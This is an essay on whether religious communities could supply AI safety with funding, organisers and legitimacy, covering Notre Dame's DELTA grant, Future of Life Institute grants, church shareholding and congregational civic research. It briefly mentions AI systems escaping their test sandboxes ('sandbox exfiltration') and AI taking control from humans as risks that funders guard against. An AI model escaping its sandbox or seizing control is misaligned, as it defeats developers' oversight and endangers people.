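# Religious communities and AI safety: funding, social capital, legitimacy and the risks of faith-based movements

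## What AI safety is and how religious communities became involved

AI safety is research and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including the harm that could follow if people lost control of them. Technical researchers look inside models to find out how they produce their outputs, test them for dangerous abilities, and try to make them harder to misuse. Others work on law, policy and advocacy. Since 2019, and much more since 2025, churches and other religious bodies have taken positions on AI, and some people in the field now hope these groups will bring it money, organisers and moral standing.

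Three other terms come up often. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers or users intend. A superintelligence is an AI system that exceeds humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument connecting them is that people can correct a weak system that pursues the wrong goal, but may not be able to correct or switch off a superintelligence, so a failure of alignment in a superintelligence could be an existential risk. Some of AI safety doesn't depend on this argument. For example, a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen is a danger even if the system does exactly what its user wants.

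Funders already treat loss of control as a practical problem. In autumn 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking body, was offering a prize of $5–20 million to get leading AI companies to inspect one another. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the inspections are meant to look for risks such as "lab leaks and sandbox exfiltration". Sandbox exfiltration means that something gets out of the closed environment where a developer tests its models.

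### A small and mostly secular field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them on technical problems. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. The author listed every AI safety organisation they could find and guessed the number of relevant staff at each. One reader, who works on technical safety in academia, objected that the count misses many people who do such research without the label. Another said that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 staff credited to their own Cambridge research centre work on the most relevant topics. The true figure is probably higher than 1,100, but the profession is still small, and many of its larger employers are in or near San Francisco and London.

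Evidence on the religion of these people is indirect. The best comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and which has supplied much of the field's staff and money. Sleegers and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, found that 79.81% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, about the same as in 2019. (3,567 people completed the survey, which asks about religion only in some years.) A much smaller poll of readers of LessWrong, a forum where a good deal of early alignment discussion took place, points the same way: in *2022 Survey Results*, 70.5% called themselves "atheist and not spiritual". More than half of those who described their family's religion there came from theist families, so many of these people seem to have left a religion rather than grown up without one. Neither survey is a sample of AI safety staff,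 and both depend on who chose to answer. Still, the gap from the general public is too wide for that to explain away. Even in the United States, only 28% of adults had no religious affiliation in 2025, according to PRRI's *Who Are Religiously Unaffiliated Americans?*

Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) classed people by the religion they identify with. It found that 75.8% of the world's population had a religious affiliation in 2020, down from 76.7% in 2010, according to Weldon's (2025) article of the same title. An older figure of about 84% still circulates, including in *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and has done more than most to bring religious leaders into the subject. Pew expects the religiously unaffiliated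 share to fall over the coming decades, mainly because of decline in China (Diamant, 2026, *The Future of the Religiously Unaffiliated Population Around the World*). All these figures measure religious identity, not how many people attend services or would listen to a cleric about technology, so three-quarters of humanity is only an upper limit on the audience.

Funding for AI safety is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, until recently Open Philanthropy, gets most of its funds from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It gave $409 million of the roughly $566 million listed in Manifund's table for 2025, or about 72%, though some grants may be counted twice because funders give through one another. For 2026, the table lists $1 billion from Coefficient out of about $1.85 billion. This is a smaller share, and the $1 billion is allocated to catastrophic risks in general. Another funder, the Survival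 and Flourishing Fund, also draws on Moskovitz, who supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main 2026 round. None of the thirteen funders in the table is a religious body.

### What religious communities could supply

Funding is the simplest of the three resources. More money would pay for more work, but the stronger case is for money from new sources. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with many sellers and one buyer. An organisation that Coefficient turns down has few other places to go, and an idea it dislikes may never be tried. Coefficient argues that new donors could broaden the coalition behind AI safety and support groups that its main funder is not well placed to fund. It estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are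 two to five times as cost-effective as that funder's marginal grants. The estimate deserves some caution because Coefficient is recruiting these donors, but the argument that they are better placed to fund some groups doesn't depend on it. One of the biggest new sources for 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a religious donor with no such stake would have some value for its independence alone.

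Social capital means the trust, networks and habits of cooperation that let a group act together. A congregation already has a meeting place, a weekly audience, a list of members and people used to being asked for help. AI safety has very little of this. The organisations classed as advocacy in the 2025 field count have 79 full-time staff in total, and the largest, Pause AI, has 20. The Future of Life Institute credits religions with "unmatched experience and reach in organising communities", which is hard to dispute given how few people work in AI safety advocacy. That reach does not guarantee that members would use their networks for AI safety.

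AI safety may most lack legitimacy, which is the belief among the public or officials that a person or cause has a right to be heard and heeded. About 77% of respondents to the 2022 effective altruism survey placed themselves on the political left and 2.9% on the right, which makes it awkward for the field to approach conservative legislators. By contrast, white evangelicals are roughly a quarter of American voters, according to *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025). Bishops and pastors can also condemn a technology as wrong, while researchers are usually limited to warning about its risks.

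### Ministry, ethics and the most advanced systems

"Religious engagement with AI" covers at least three activities, and counting them together will make religious work on AI safety look much bigger than it is.

The use of AI in ministry has almost nothing to do with whether anyone can control a superintelligence. Magisterium AI, for example, is a chatbot that answers questions about Catholic teaching. The United Methodist Church offers a resource on "AI for Ministry", itself edited with AI, and one of its podcasts discussed "Text with Jesus", an app with a chatbot that plays Jesus, mostly favourably. These uses raise questions about authority and honesty, but a church may be busy with those questions while having no view on controlling a superintelligence.

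Most official church documents on AI deal with general AI ethics, which covers privacy, bias, work, warfare, healthcare and the effect of chatbots on children. Mobley (2025), in *AI: Christian Churches Respond*, surveyed the larger American denominations one by one. The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America's report of December 2025, for instance, discusses biased hiring software and an insurer's automated denial of more than 300,000 claims. Mobley found no public statement on AI from the Anglican Church in North America or the Presbyterian Church in America.

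Work on the risks of the most advanced systems is the rarest of the three and the only one that is AI safety in the strict sense. It covers whether companies should build superintelligence, who could stop them and what happens if control fails. A single document can combine AI safety with other concerns. In a May 2025 letter to President Trump, evangelical leaders warned about both out-of-control AI and the automation of human labour.

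### From the Southern Baptist statement to December 2026

The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* on 11 April 2019. About 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed it, including the convention's president, J. D. Greear. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) called it the most prominent treatment of the subject among American evangelicals. The magazine was not entirely independent, since its editor in chief had signed the statement.

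The statement's twelve articles, each made up of affirmations and denials, rest on the doctrine of the image of God, which holds that God gave humans a unique worth. The statement concludes from this that people may use AI to inform their moral decisions but may not hand over accountability for them, because a technology "is not a moral agent". It also condemns AI made for sexual pleasure and the "manipulative and coercive" use of data, and says that even informed consent does not by itself make the use of personal data right.

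Two passages bear on AI safety, and they pull in different directions. One denies that any technology should ever "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God gave to humanity. Someone who wanted a religious argument against building systems beyond human control could start there. But the final article says that Christians do not fear the future, since nothing humans create can thwart God's plan or "supplant humanity as His image-bearers". Read strictly, that makes the worst outcome impossible, and a reader could fairly conclude that there is no urgent work to do. (A believer could reply that God's plan might survive a great many human disasters.)

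Early readers outside the commission mostly welcomed the statement but wanted more from it. David Brenner, a founding member of AI and Faith, thought it was strong on theology but weaker on the practical problems of cutting-edge technology. Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed a draft, called it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the people who develop AI. Parker's criticism remains relevant because much of the later argument is about the motives of AI companies.

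The list below gives the main steps from there to the end of 2026. Many of the 2024 and 2025 events come from the Future of Life Institute's record of meetings it hosted, supported or attended, so the list probably overstates the institute's role.

- **April 2019:** The Southern Baptist commission published its statement.
- **February 2020:** The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that Microsoft and IBM signed.
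- **2023:** The Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution which, as Mobley reports, asked that human dignity be central to any rules for AI.
- **November 2024:** Christian and Muslim leaders met in Abuja and agreed that religious leaders should help to set Nigeria's direction on AI.
- **January 2025:** The Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a long document on human and artificial intelligence.
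- **May 2025:** The new pope, Leo XIV, chose a name that recalled an earlier technological revolution, and evangelical leaders sent their letter to Trump.
- **July 2025:** Twenty-five African bishops and archbishops discussed the race to build human-level AI at a consultation in Nairobi.
- **September 2025:** A working group at the Vatican, with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among its members, asked Leo to back "moral red lines" (uses or kinds of AI that no one may build or permit), including a ban on developing superintelligence.
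- **Early November 2025:** Latter-day Saint scholars, technologists and religious leaders met in Salt Lake City to work out a theological response to AI risks.
- **Later in November 2025:** A coalition of 43 faith leaders urged Congress to reject preemption, a federal rule that would stop US states from making their own AI laws, as Chow reports.
- **May 2026:** The Future of Life Institute published a guide to *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo's first encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter), which is about AI.
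- **By December 2026:** Religious bodies had issued many statements on AI, while the most recent Manifund table, from November, still showed no religious body among the main funders of AI safety.

### Two expectations

Optimists believe faith groups can turn a specialist worry into a mass cause, and they have some evidence that religious people are receptive. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, interviewed 40 faith leaders about technology, and many objected to pushing AI through as fast as possible. Brad Littlejohn, who co-leads a network of religious leaders and policy writers, told Chow that more and more conservative Christians realise they disagree with the Trump administration on the speed of AI development. This evidence is limited, since 40 interviews are not a representative survey and Littlejohn is describing the success of a movement he helps organise.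 If the optimists are right, the effect should be measurable in things such as volunteers, donations and votes for rules on the most advanced systems.

The opposite expectation is that religious groups will divert AI safety or discredit it. Pastors hear about teenagers attached to chatbots and parishioners afraid of losing their jobs. A movement that grows out of those conversations may win good laws on both issues but never address superintelligence, and this diversion would be easy to miss because it would look like success. The fear of discredit is older. People who work on existential risk have tended to avoid religious ideas, partly because a wish for meaning could shape their forecasts and partly because critics could dismiss those forecasts as another prophecy of the end of the world.

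Both expectations could turn out partly true, and much depends on whether congregations' ordinary concerns lead them to the extraordinary ones. The two coincide, at least for a while, in the fight over preemption, because a broad federal ban on state AI laws could stop a state from protecting children from chatbots and also from regulating the most powerful models. A bill that dealt only with chatbots would separate the two concerns again.

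## Who pays for religious work on AI

Religious foundations fund projects on AI, most of which teach believers how to live with the technology. Secular AI safety donors give religious groups far smaller sums to take an interest in the most advanced systems. Optimists hope that religious money will fund AI safety itself, but very little does.

### Lilly Endowment and the DELTA Network

In December 2025, Lilly Endowment gave $50.8 million to the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana, for a project on faith and AI called the DELTA Network. This appears to be the largest grant yet for religious work on AI. Lilly Endowment is a private foundation in Indianapolis, created in 1937 by the family behind the drug company Eli Lilly. It gives to religion, education and its home state.

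The project began in 2024 with a one-year planning grant of $539,000. It first focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Meghan Sullivan, the philosopher who leads the project, said that "AGI is developing quickly" and that faith traditions could help build ethical frameworks for it, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Notre Dame lands grant to create faith-based ethical framework for AI*. The Notre Dame Ethics Initiative's *2025 Year-End Update* (2025) reports that the grant paid for 200 focus groups and interviews with scholars, industry experts and faith leaders, and then for a summit in September 2025.

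DELTA stands for five Christian values, according to *Notre Dame’s $50M grant aims to bring faith-based ethics to AI future* (Heatherington, 2026). Dignity is the inherent worth of every human. Embodiment means that people are bodily, relational and mortal. Love is where Christian ethics begins, transcendence covers whatever draws people beyond themselves, and agency is human freedom and moral responsibility. Agency in particular could support an argument against uncontrollable AI, but so far the project's leaders talk mostly about personal choices, such as whether and how to use a chatbot.

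The $50.8 million pays for work with educators, pastoral leaders and the general public. Heatherington reports plans for up to 50 college courses on AI ethics, help for bishops and pastors who want to learn about AI, conversations with evangelical, Methodist and Presbyterian churches, and a site in Silicon Valley. Notre Dame's student newspaper also reports plans for a second hub in the Northeast and a signature university course (The Observer's *University receives $50.8 million grant for AI ethics*).

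None of the published plans includes technical safety research, and they include little policy work. "We're not directly focused on changing technology policy," Sullivan told Heatherington, explaining that the project is interested in "forming the souls of users". On its website for DELTA, the University of Notre Dame writes "This is not a tech project" and lists safety, along with privacy and data security, among "the basics" that other conversations already cover. In Trust's *Reflecting in an AI World* reports that project leaders also think discussions of AI ethics focus too narrowly on technical safeguards. By safeguards they mean protections for privacy and against bias, so they may not have been thinking of loss of control.

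Julia French, the programme manager for the grant, told The Observer that AI is on its way and that there is "not much that we can do to mitigate its rollout". People who want governments to forbid superintelligence believe the opposite. Heatherington opens the article with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent risk that AI takes control from humans, asks who is working on keeping humans in control, and offers Notre Dame as one answer. Nothing Sullivan describes in the article would directly reduce that risk. The Silicon Valley site could help indirectly by reaching people who build these systems, and a student from one of the courses could end up drafting AI law, but nobody can measure these effects yet.

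DELTA also gives some of its money to other organisations. Heinzekehr, in *Institute for Ethics and the Common Good awards faith and AI rapid response grants*, lists 12 recipients that share more than $800,000, an average of about $67,000 each. More than 160 had applied. Seven of the 12 are schools and an eighth is a parish with a school. Marin Catholic High School in California will run a contest in which student teams design projects to strengthen "human formation in the age of AI". The National Association of Evangelicals will ask Christian leaders what they need and write resources for pastors. The project closest to AI safety may be a catechism on the "prospects and perils" of AI from the Center for Christianity & Public Life. None of the 12 descriptions mentions technical research, legislation or superintelligence.

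Lilly never offered this money for AI safety, so it would be unfair to call the grant a diversion of AI safety funds. DELTA is also not unusually large by the foundation's standards. In November 2025, the foundation announced 48 grants worth more than $232 million for projects that tell stories about Christian life (Lilly Endowment, 2025). A year later, it gave Indiana's colleges and universities nearly six times what DELTA received, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Lilly Endowment gives Indiana colleges $291M for AI implementation* (2026).

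Lilly Endowment's newer religious grants on AI follow the pattern of DELTA. Through an initiative called "Growing in Faith in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", it gave $75,000 to Saint Meinrad, a Benedictine archabbey in southern Indiana, to study how AI affects the faith of young adults (Saint Meinrad Archabbey, *Saint Meinrad awarded $75,000 Lilly Endowment grant to explore faith formation*, 2026). The initiative aims to improve young people's well-being and "deepen their faith", according to The Record's *St. Meinrad awarded Lilly grant to help youth navigate the digital age*. The John Templeton Foundation, another large funder, made a similar choice in November 2026, when it gave Notre Dame $2.04 million to help more than 50 academics develop courses that draw on the DELTA values (Heinzekehr, *John Templeton Foundation awards Institute for Ethics and the Common Good new grant*).

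### The Future of Life Institute's grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), by contrast, funds religious groups because it wants them to draw moral limits around AI development, "above all, to avoid systems that are uncontrollable". Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, which closed in February 2026, offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. Projects could run for three years, but FLI committed only the first year's money at the start and favoured work that would show results within that year.

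FLI has since listed 16 projects. The table below groups them by tradition.

| Tradition | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelical | 4 | The Gospel Coalition, a large evangelical website, covers AI in a podcast, a women's conference and training for ministry leaders |
| Other Protestant and ecumenical | 2 | A network of about 350 churches in over 120 countries sets out red lines for AI |
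| Catholic | 2 | New Polity, a media organisation, holds an event in Washington for Catholics opposed to "inhuman powerful AI" |
| Orthodox Christian | 2 | Scholars from several national churches study the effects of AI on persons, children and family |
| Latter-day Saint | 1 | A conference in Utah leads to a new multifaith council on AI |
| Muslim | 2 | Scholars from the Middle East and North Africa write a declaration on Islamic principles for AI |
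| Christian and Muslim | 1 | An African initiative prepares religious leaders to respond to AI |
| Hindu | 1 | A group in India drafts a consensus statement and moral boundaries for AI development |
| Jewish | 1 | A Reform project teaches rabbis about AI and plans interfaith partnerships |

Eleven of the sixteen are purely Christian. The list gives no amounts, but if FLI kept to its own limits, the total is between $480,000 and $1.5 million, or at most $94,000 each on average. Lilly's grant to Notre Dame is about 34 times the $1.5 million maximum.

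Almost all of these projects educate leaders or produce statements, and only a few of the summaries explicitly address the most advanced systems. The clearest example is the church network, which wants to guide global governance that "mitigates the risks of advanced AI". A project at Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, will instead write a curriculum on the dangers of "social AI".

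FLI required every grant proposal to name red lines and encouraged applicants to make them more precise during the project. It also forbids grantees to spend the money on political candidates, causes unrelated to AI, or lobbying, which US law defines roughly as trying to influence particular legislation. A grantee can therefore use the money to teach a congregation about superintelligence, or to publish a declaration that nobody should build it, but needs other funding to campaign for or against a specific bill. This restriction is awkward for groups whose most visible political success so far has been in the fight over preemption.

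The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had included religious groups in an earlier and larger programme. Its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* offered up to $5 million in 2025, in grants of $100,000 to $500,000. Two of the 14 recipients had religious projects, while others worked with trade unions, parents and artists. Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI set out to find where Buddhists might take part in AI safety. The other religious project is a partnership between the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and AI and Faith, an interfaith network. It is starting with evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques in the Bay Area and the Seattle-Tacoma region, according to the think tank's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*. FLI's *2025 Grants* also includes support for Organized Intelligence, the Latter-day Saint conference in Utah, which won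 money again in 2026.

### What a small share of religious giving would add

Americans gave $151.58 billion to religion in 2025, more than to any other kind of charity, according to Giving USA's annual estimate, *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). The grants in Manifund's table of AI safety funders total about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Comparing a small share of religious giving with AI safety grants gives a rough idea of what religious donors could add.

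| Share of giving to religion | Amount per year | Compared with AI safety funding in 2025 | Compared with AI safety funding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $15.2 million | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | $151.6 million | 27% | 8.2% |

The AI safety totals are less certain than they look. The 2025 figure leaves out any grants that Coefficient Giving does not make public. The 2026 figure relies partly on funders' stated plans, and for Longview, which advises large donors, Manifund doubled the growth from the first half of the year.

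Still, the orders of magnitude are probably right. One dollar in every ten thousand (0.01%) would help a few organisations but barely change the field's total funding. It is about half of what a single technical research group raised in 2025, going by *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). One dollar in every thousand would nearly equal everything that funders other than Coefficient gave in 2025 (about $157 million). Either sum would have meant far more in 2017, when funding for the whole field was about $9 million, according to an estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. That is less than even the 0.01% share would bring in today.

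These figures overstate how much money is available for work on AI. Giving USA defines "religion" as congregations and related bodies such as religious media and missionary societies, according to *Study Finds Giving Exceeded $600 Billion in 2025* from ECFA, which accredits evangelical charities. Most of that money is already committed to uses such as paying clergy, heating buildings and supporting missionaries, and a church can't legally spend a gift to its roof fund on anything else.

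Local budgets are also tight. Rueda (2026), in *Churches, pay attention*, writes that pastors describe the drop in giving as a permanent shift, not a temporary one. Giving USA's national figure is better, with giving to religion flat after inflation, but total giving rose 3% that year. Contreras (2026), in *The Sunday collection plate faces a new reality*, reports that religion's share of American charity has fallen from nearly half to about a quarter in three decades. Over roughly the last decade of that period, the share of adults who seldom or never attend services rose from 42% to 53%. David King, who directs a research institute on religious giving, told Contreras that "fewer donors" are "giving more per capita". A pastor who depends on a shrinking group of older donors has good reason to avoid surprising them with a new cause. The retreat from organised religion seems to have largely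 levelled off in recent years, so the donor base may stop shrinking.

The last reason is that nobody controls the $151.58 billion. Hundreds of thousands of congregations would each have to decide to give up their tenth of a percent, and most have never heard of AI safety. A foundation can make a grant with one decision. Lilly's grant to Notre Dame equals about 0.03% of all American giving to religion, three times the lower figure in the table.

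The Giving USA figure for religion understates how much religious people give, because it counts their gifts to hospitals, universities and relief agencies under other categories. (The grant to Notre Dame probably belongs under education.) ECFA notes an earlier suggestion from Giving USA that faith-based generosity could account for as much as 75% of all charitable giving, which would be about $463 billion in 2025. That figure better reflects how much religious people give, but it is less useful for estimating what any church could redirect. The lower row of the table looks out of reach through ordinary collections, while the upper row looks possible if a few foundations or wealthy believers take an interest.

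### Whether AI safety still needs the money

The case for religious money was stronger when the field had less money. Manifund's totals more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, and more may be coming. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a "funding shock" and asks how much new money the field could use well. Chuzeville starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37–100 billion a year of spending on all causes. Much of that will never reach AI safety, because some donors can't sell their assets quickly, some will pay out slowly and many will prefer other causes. But 5% of $37 billion would equal the whole 2026 total in Manifund's table.

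Money is probably no longer the main constraint on technical AI safety research, and an extra $15 million from churches would change little. If the field had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, it already had roughly half a million dollars for each of them, though some of this paid for computing and for work outside that count. More money can't quickly produce experienced researchers or managers.

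Advocacy is different, partly because it is so small. If an advocacy group spends $150,000 a year on each employee, including overheads, the $15.2 million in the upper row of the table would pay for about 100 people, more than the 79 in advocacy organisations in the 2025 field count.

A funder's independence from AI companies matters most here too. Many of AI safety's main backers have a financial link to the companies that safety advocates want to restrain. Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies most of the money for Coefficient Giving's grants, and Jaan Tallinn, long the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were both early investors in Anthropic. Both have still funded critics of AI companies, but their investments give opponents an easy line of attack, since a bill that burdens one developer may help another. The source of funding doesn't change whether a technical result is true,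 but a group that testifies against an AI company will have to answer questions about its donors. For watchdogs and campaigners, a few million dollars from people with no stake in AI could be more useful than a much larger grant from investors in AI companies.

Religious money can still come with ties to AI companies. The institute that runs DELTA also houses a technology ethics lab that it shares with IBM, and the lab held its 2025 conference at IBM's headquarters. Lilly's wealth comes from medicines, so its grant is about as free of AI interests as a large grant can be.

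### Churches as shareholders

Pension funds, religious orders and church endowments also own shares, which they can use to put pressure on companies without raising donations. In the United States, an investor who has held enough stock for long enough can submit a resolution of up to 500 words for a vote at the company's annual meeting. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission set the thresholds at $25,000 of stock for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. The company must print the resolution in the papers it sends to shareholders unless it has grounds to exclude it, such as that the resolution concerns ordinary business. Boards usually recommend that shareholders vote against these resolutions.

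Most resolutions are advisory, so a company can ignore even one that wins a majority. Investors often file them to get the company to publish information or meet them, and may withdraw a resolution once the company agrees. A vote of 20% or 30% can also embarrass a board into doing these things. Under the 2020 rules, a resolution generally needed 5% support the first time, 15% the second and 25% after that to return within three years, so a very low vote could prevent investors from filing it again soon. In the United States, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition that includes many Catholic orders and Protestant pension boards, helps its members coordinate filings.

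This method works much better for requesting disclosure, such as a report on how a company assesses the dangers of its AI systems, than for stopping a company from building something. At Meta and Alphabet, special classes of shares give the founders a majority of the votes, so outside investors can't pass anything the founders oppose. OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held in 2025, so these rules didn't apply to them. Owning shares also complicates religious investors' claim to independence. A church pension fund that holds technology stocks gains when the AI industry grows, and its trustees have a legal duty to pay pensions.

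### The dependence problem

Religious voices are useful to AI safety because people see them as independent of the field. If an AI safety group funds them, a legislator or journalist may discount what they say. An opponent could discredit them without showing that anyone lied, just by pointing out that Hindu, Muslim and Orthodox Christian statements against uncontrollable AI all came from groups with the same funder, which had asked every applicant for red lines. The statements could then look like one organisation's campaign rather than several traditions reaching the same conclusion. Critics made a similar complaint about the Evangelical Climate Initiative, which took money from secular foundations.

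FLI replies in its request for proposals that it is "obviously up to each group to decide what their red lines are". The list of projects gives this some support. If FLI only wanted allies against superintelligence, it probably would not have chosen a project on children and family, or one on the spiritual dangers of social AI. FLI also did not invent religious worries about machines that usurp human authority, which the Southern Baptist statement expressed in 2019. Grantees can be open about the arrangement, too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* names FLI and the grant programme.

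FLI can influence the outcome without dictating positions, and the reply addresses only the charge of dictating them. FLI chooses which groups receive money, refers applicants to its own position on AI so that they can "assess alignment", and gives two examples of suitable red lines, both opposing smarter-than-human systems. A group that thinks superintelligence would be a gift from God could apply but would be unlikely to win a grant. Renewal depends on "satisfactory progress", and for a small organisation a second grant may decide whether its staff keep their jobs. FLI does promise one recipient of its 2025 grants, a journalism project, that it will not exercise editorial control. The request for religious projects contains no such promise, though FLI could easily add one.

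Depending on a religious funder also has effects. Lilly's $50.8 million made up most of the roughly $60 million in outside grants that Notre Dame's ethics programme reported for 2025. All twelve groups that received DELTA's rapid response grants are working through the DELTA framework, which is a stricter intellectual condition than FLI's requirement that groups choose their own red lines. Hardly anyone calls those groups compromised, because people expect a Christian funder to pay Christian schools to teach Christian values. FLI draws suspicion because it funds a community other than its own.

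A church can best answer that suspicion by spending some of its own money. If a denomination accepts $100,000 from FLI and adds $20,000 from its own budget, or continues the work after the grant ends, outsiders have some evidence that its members care about the subject. Public disagreement with the funder would be stronger evidence. Most of the 2026 projects are only months old, so there has been little time for any of this to happen.

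## Congregations as a source of volunteers and organisers

Advocacy groups need people as well as money, and congregations can supply many of them. Political scientists have spent decades studying how American congregations get their members to vote, volunteer and lobby, so the general process is fairly well understood. Much less is known about whether it works for AI. Since 2024, religious groups and their partners have produced courses, handbooks and declarations about AI, but none of the projects described below has published a count of the people who took action afterwards.

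### From a Sunday service to a public hearing

Suppose a state legislature plans a hearing next month on a bill to make AI companies test their most powerful models. An advocacy group wants 20 local people to write to the committee and two to testify. If it starts with strangers, it has to find them, persuade them and show them what to do. A congregation has several advantages here, roughly in this order:

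1. Members meet every week, so an organiser can reach them without buying advertisements or building a mailing list.
2. A pastor, rabbi or imam they trust can raise the subject. Most people can't judge forecasts about superintelligence for themselves, so a lot depends on who tells them.
3. Some members already know how to run things. Someone who has chaired the building committee can chair a meeting about the bill, and someone who reads aloud at services can probably face a row of legislators.
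4. A friend asks them to take part. Many people agree with a cause and never act on it because nobody asks them, and it is harder to ignore a friend after the service than an email.
5. The congregation passes the request to others through its denomination, a local ministers' association or an interfaith council.

A popular podcast shares two of a congregation's advantages, a regular audience and a host people trust. But its listeners don't get practice chairing meetings, and they don't sit beside people who might suggest going to a hearing together.

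### Civic skills and strict churches

The best-known research on the third step is by Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady, who surveyed more than 15,000 Americans and then interviewed 2,517 of them in person, according to their essay in The American Prospect. *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) treats political participation as requiring time, money and civic skills, meaning the ability to communicate and organise. Well-educated people often learn these skills at work. Churches teach them more evenly across social classes, and an American blue-collar worker was more likely to practise them in a church than in a union, mostly because so few blue-collar workers belonged to unions.

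This matters for AI safety because most people working in the field are highly educated, and legislators already hear disproportionately from people like them. Congregations could supply organisers from other backgrounds, such as a bus driver who has run a food bank for ten years. However, the interviews date from 1990, and fewer Americans attend church now.

*Acts of Faith* (Campbell, 2004) used the same survey to compare types of church. Respondents reported how many hours a week they gave to church work, apart from attending services, and whether, at church, they had written a letter, helped to make decisions at a meeting, planned or chaired a meeting, or given a speech.

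| Tradition | Hours of church work per week | Practised at least one civic skill at church |
|---|---|---|
| White evangelical Protestant | 2.3 | 26.5% |
| Mainline Protestant | 1.0 | 21% |
| Catholic | 0.86 | 10% |

The Catholic figure is a reason to doubt that a pope's words will lead to local organising. Verba and colleagues attribute it to the church's hierarchy, which leaves fewer jobs to ordinary members. A bishop can get a message to every parish quickly, but a parish may have few people who are used to acting on it.

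Campbell argues that evangelical churches often keep their members out of politics, even though evangelicals look like the best recruits in this table. These churches are "strict", meaning that they ask a lot of their members and discourage competing activities. The demands put off people who would enjoy the benefits without contributing, so those who remain are committed and know one another well, but they also have less time for anything else. Campbell found that evangelicals who spent more hours on church work were less politically active. Verba and colleagues had found no such trade-off in the population as a whole.

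The same close networks can produce a burst of activity when members believe something threatens their values. Campbell tested this with two elections in Alabama, where churches had campaigned against legalised gambling, and found evidence of both effects. The study used ecological inference, which estimates how groups voted from the totals for whole areas and so provides weaker evidence than individual records would. Campbell also excluded African Americans from most of the analysis because Black churches have a different political history.

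If Campbell is right, evangelical churches are better suited to a short fight with a deadline, such as a vote in Congress on preemption, than to years of attending consultations on technical standards. The issue also has to feel like a threat to the faith. Chatbots that form sexual relationships with teenagers clearly qualify, and a company that talks about building a god might, but a dispute over how much computing power should trigger a safety test probably doesn't.

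### Do churches make people more active?

Robert Putnam, a Harvard political scientist who worked with Campbell on a broader study of American religion, said that people of faith are better citizens and better neighbours, according to Religion News Service's *Religious people are better citizens, study says* (2009). According to older figures in Christianity Today's *Christians Do Make Difference*, 50–60% of church members volunteer, compared with 30–35% of non-members, and 75–80% of members give to charity, compared with 55–60% of non-members.

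Churchgoers may volunteer more because of the kind of people who join churches. A sociable, conscientious person with a settled home is more likely both to join a church and to help at a school, and might have helped at the school without the church. If such differences explained the whole gap in volunteering between churchgoers and others, churches would not be making people more helpful, but they would still be a convenient place for a campaign to find helpful people. People may also exaggerate both their attendance and their good works.

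For *American Grace*, Putnam and Campbell interviewed about 3,100 people in 2006 and most of them again in 2007, which let them look at how the same people changed. They concluded that religion did increase volunteering and giving, mainly through friendships. People with many friends at church volunteered and gave more, whereas belief made little difference once those friendships were taken into account. This is better evidence than a single survey, but it doesn't prove that church friendships cause people to volunteer. Moving to a town or having a child, for example, may lead someone to start both attending church and helping at the school in the same year.

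I find the result about friendships plausible, and it has a practical consequence.

A sermon on superintelligence may achieve very little if listeners leave straight after the service, while a discussion group of ten friends could achieve more.

Congregations also act as organisations, not only through their individual members. Beyerlein and Chaves, in *The Political Activities of Religious Congregations in the United States*, used a 1998 survey in which one leader from each of 1,236 congregations reported on activities such as lobbying, marches, voter registration and voter guides. They found that political activity was fairly low in absolute terms but more impressive compared with that of other organisations whose main purpose isn't political. Religious traditions also specialised in different activities, so a campaign that gives every congregation the same task will suit some much better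 than others.

### Ties within a group and ties across groups

Putnam calls the ties among similar people "bonding" social capital and the ties between different groups "bridging" social capital. A strict church can fill a hearing room at short notice because of the bonding ties among its members. Its members first hear about an issue through bridging ties, which are also how a Baptist church and a mosque might come to send people to the same hearing.

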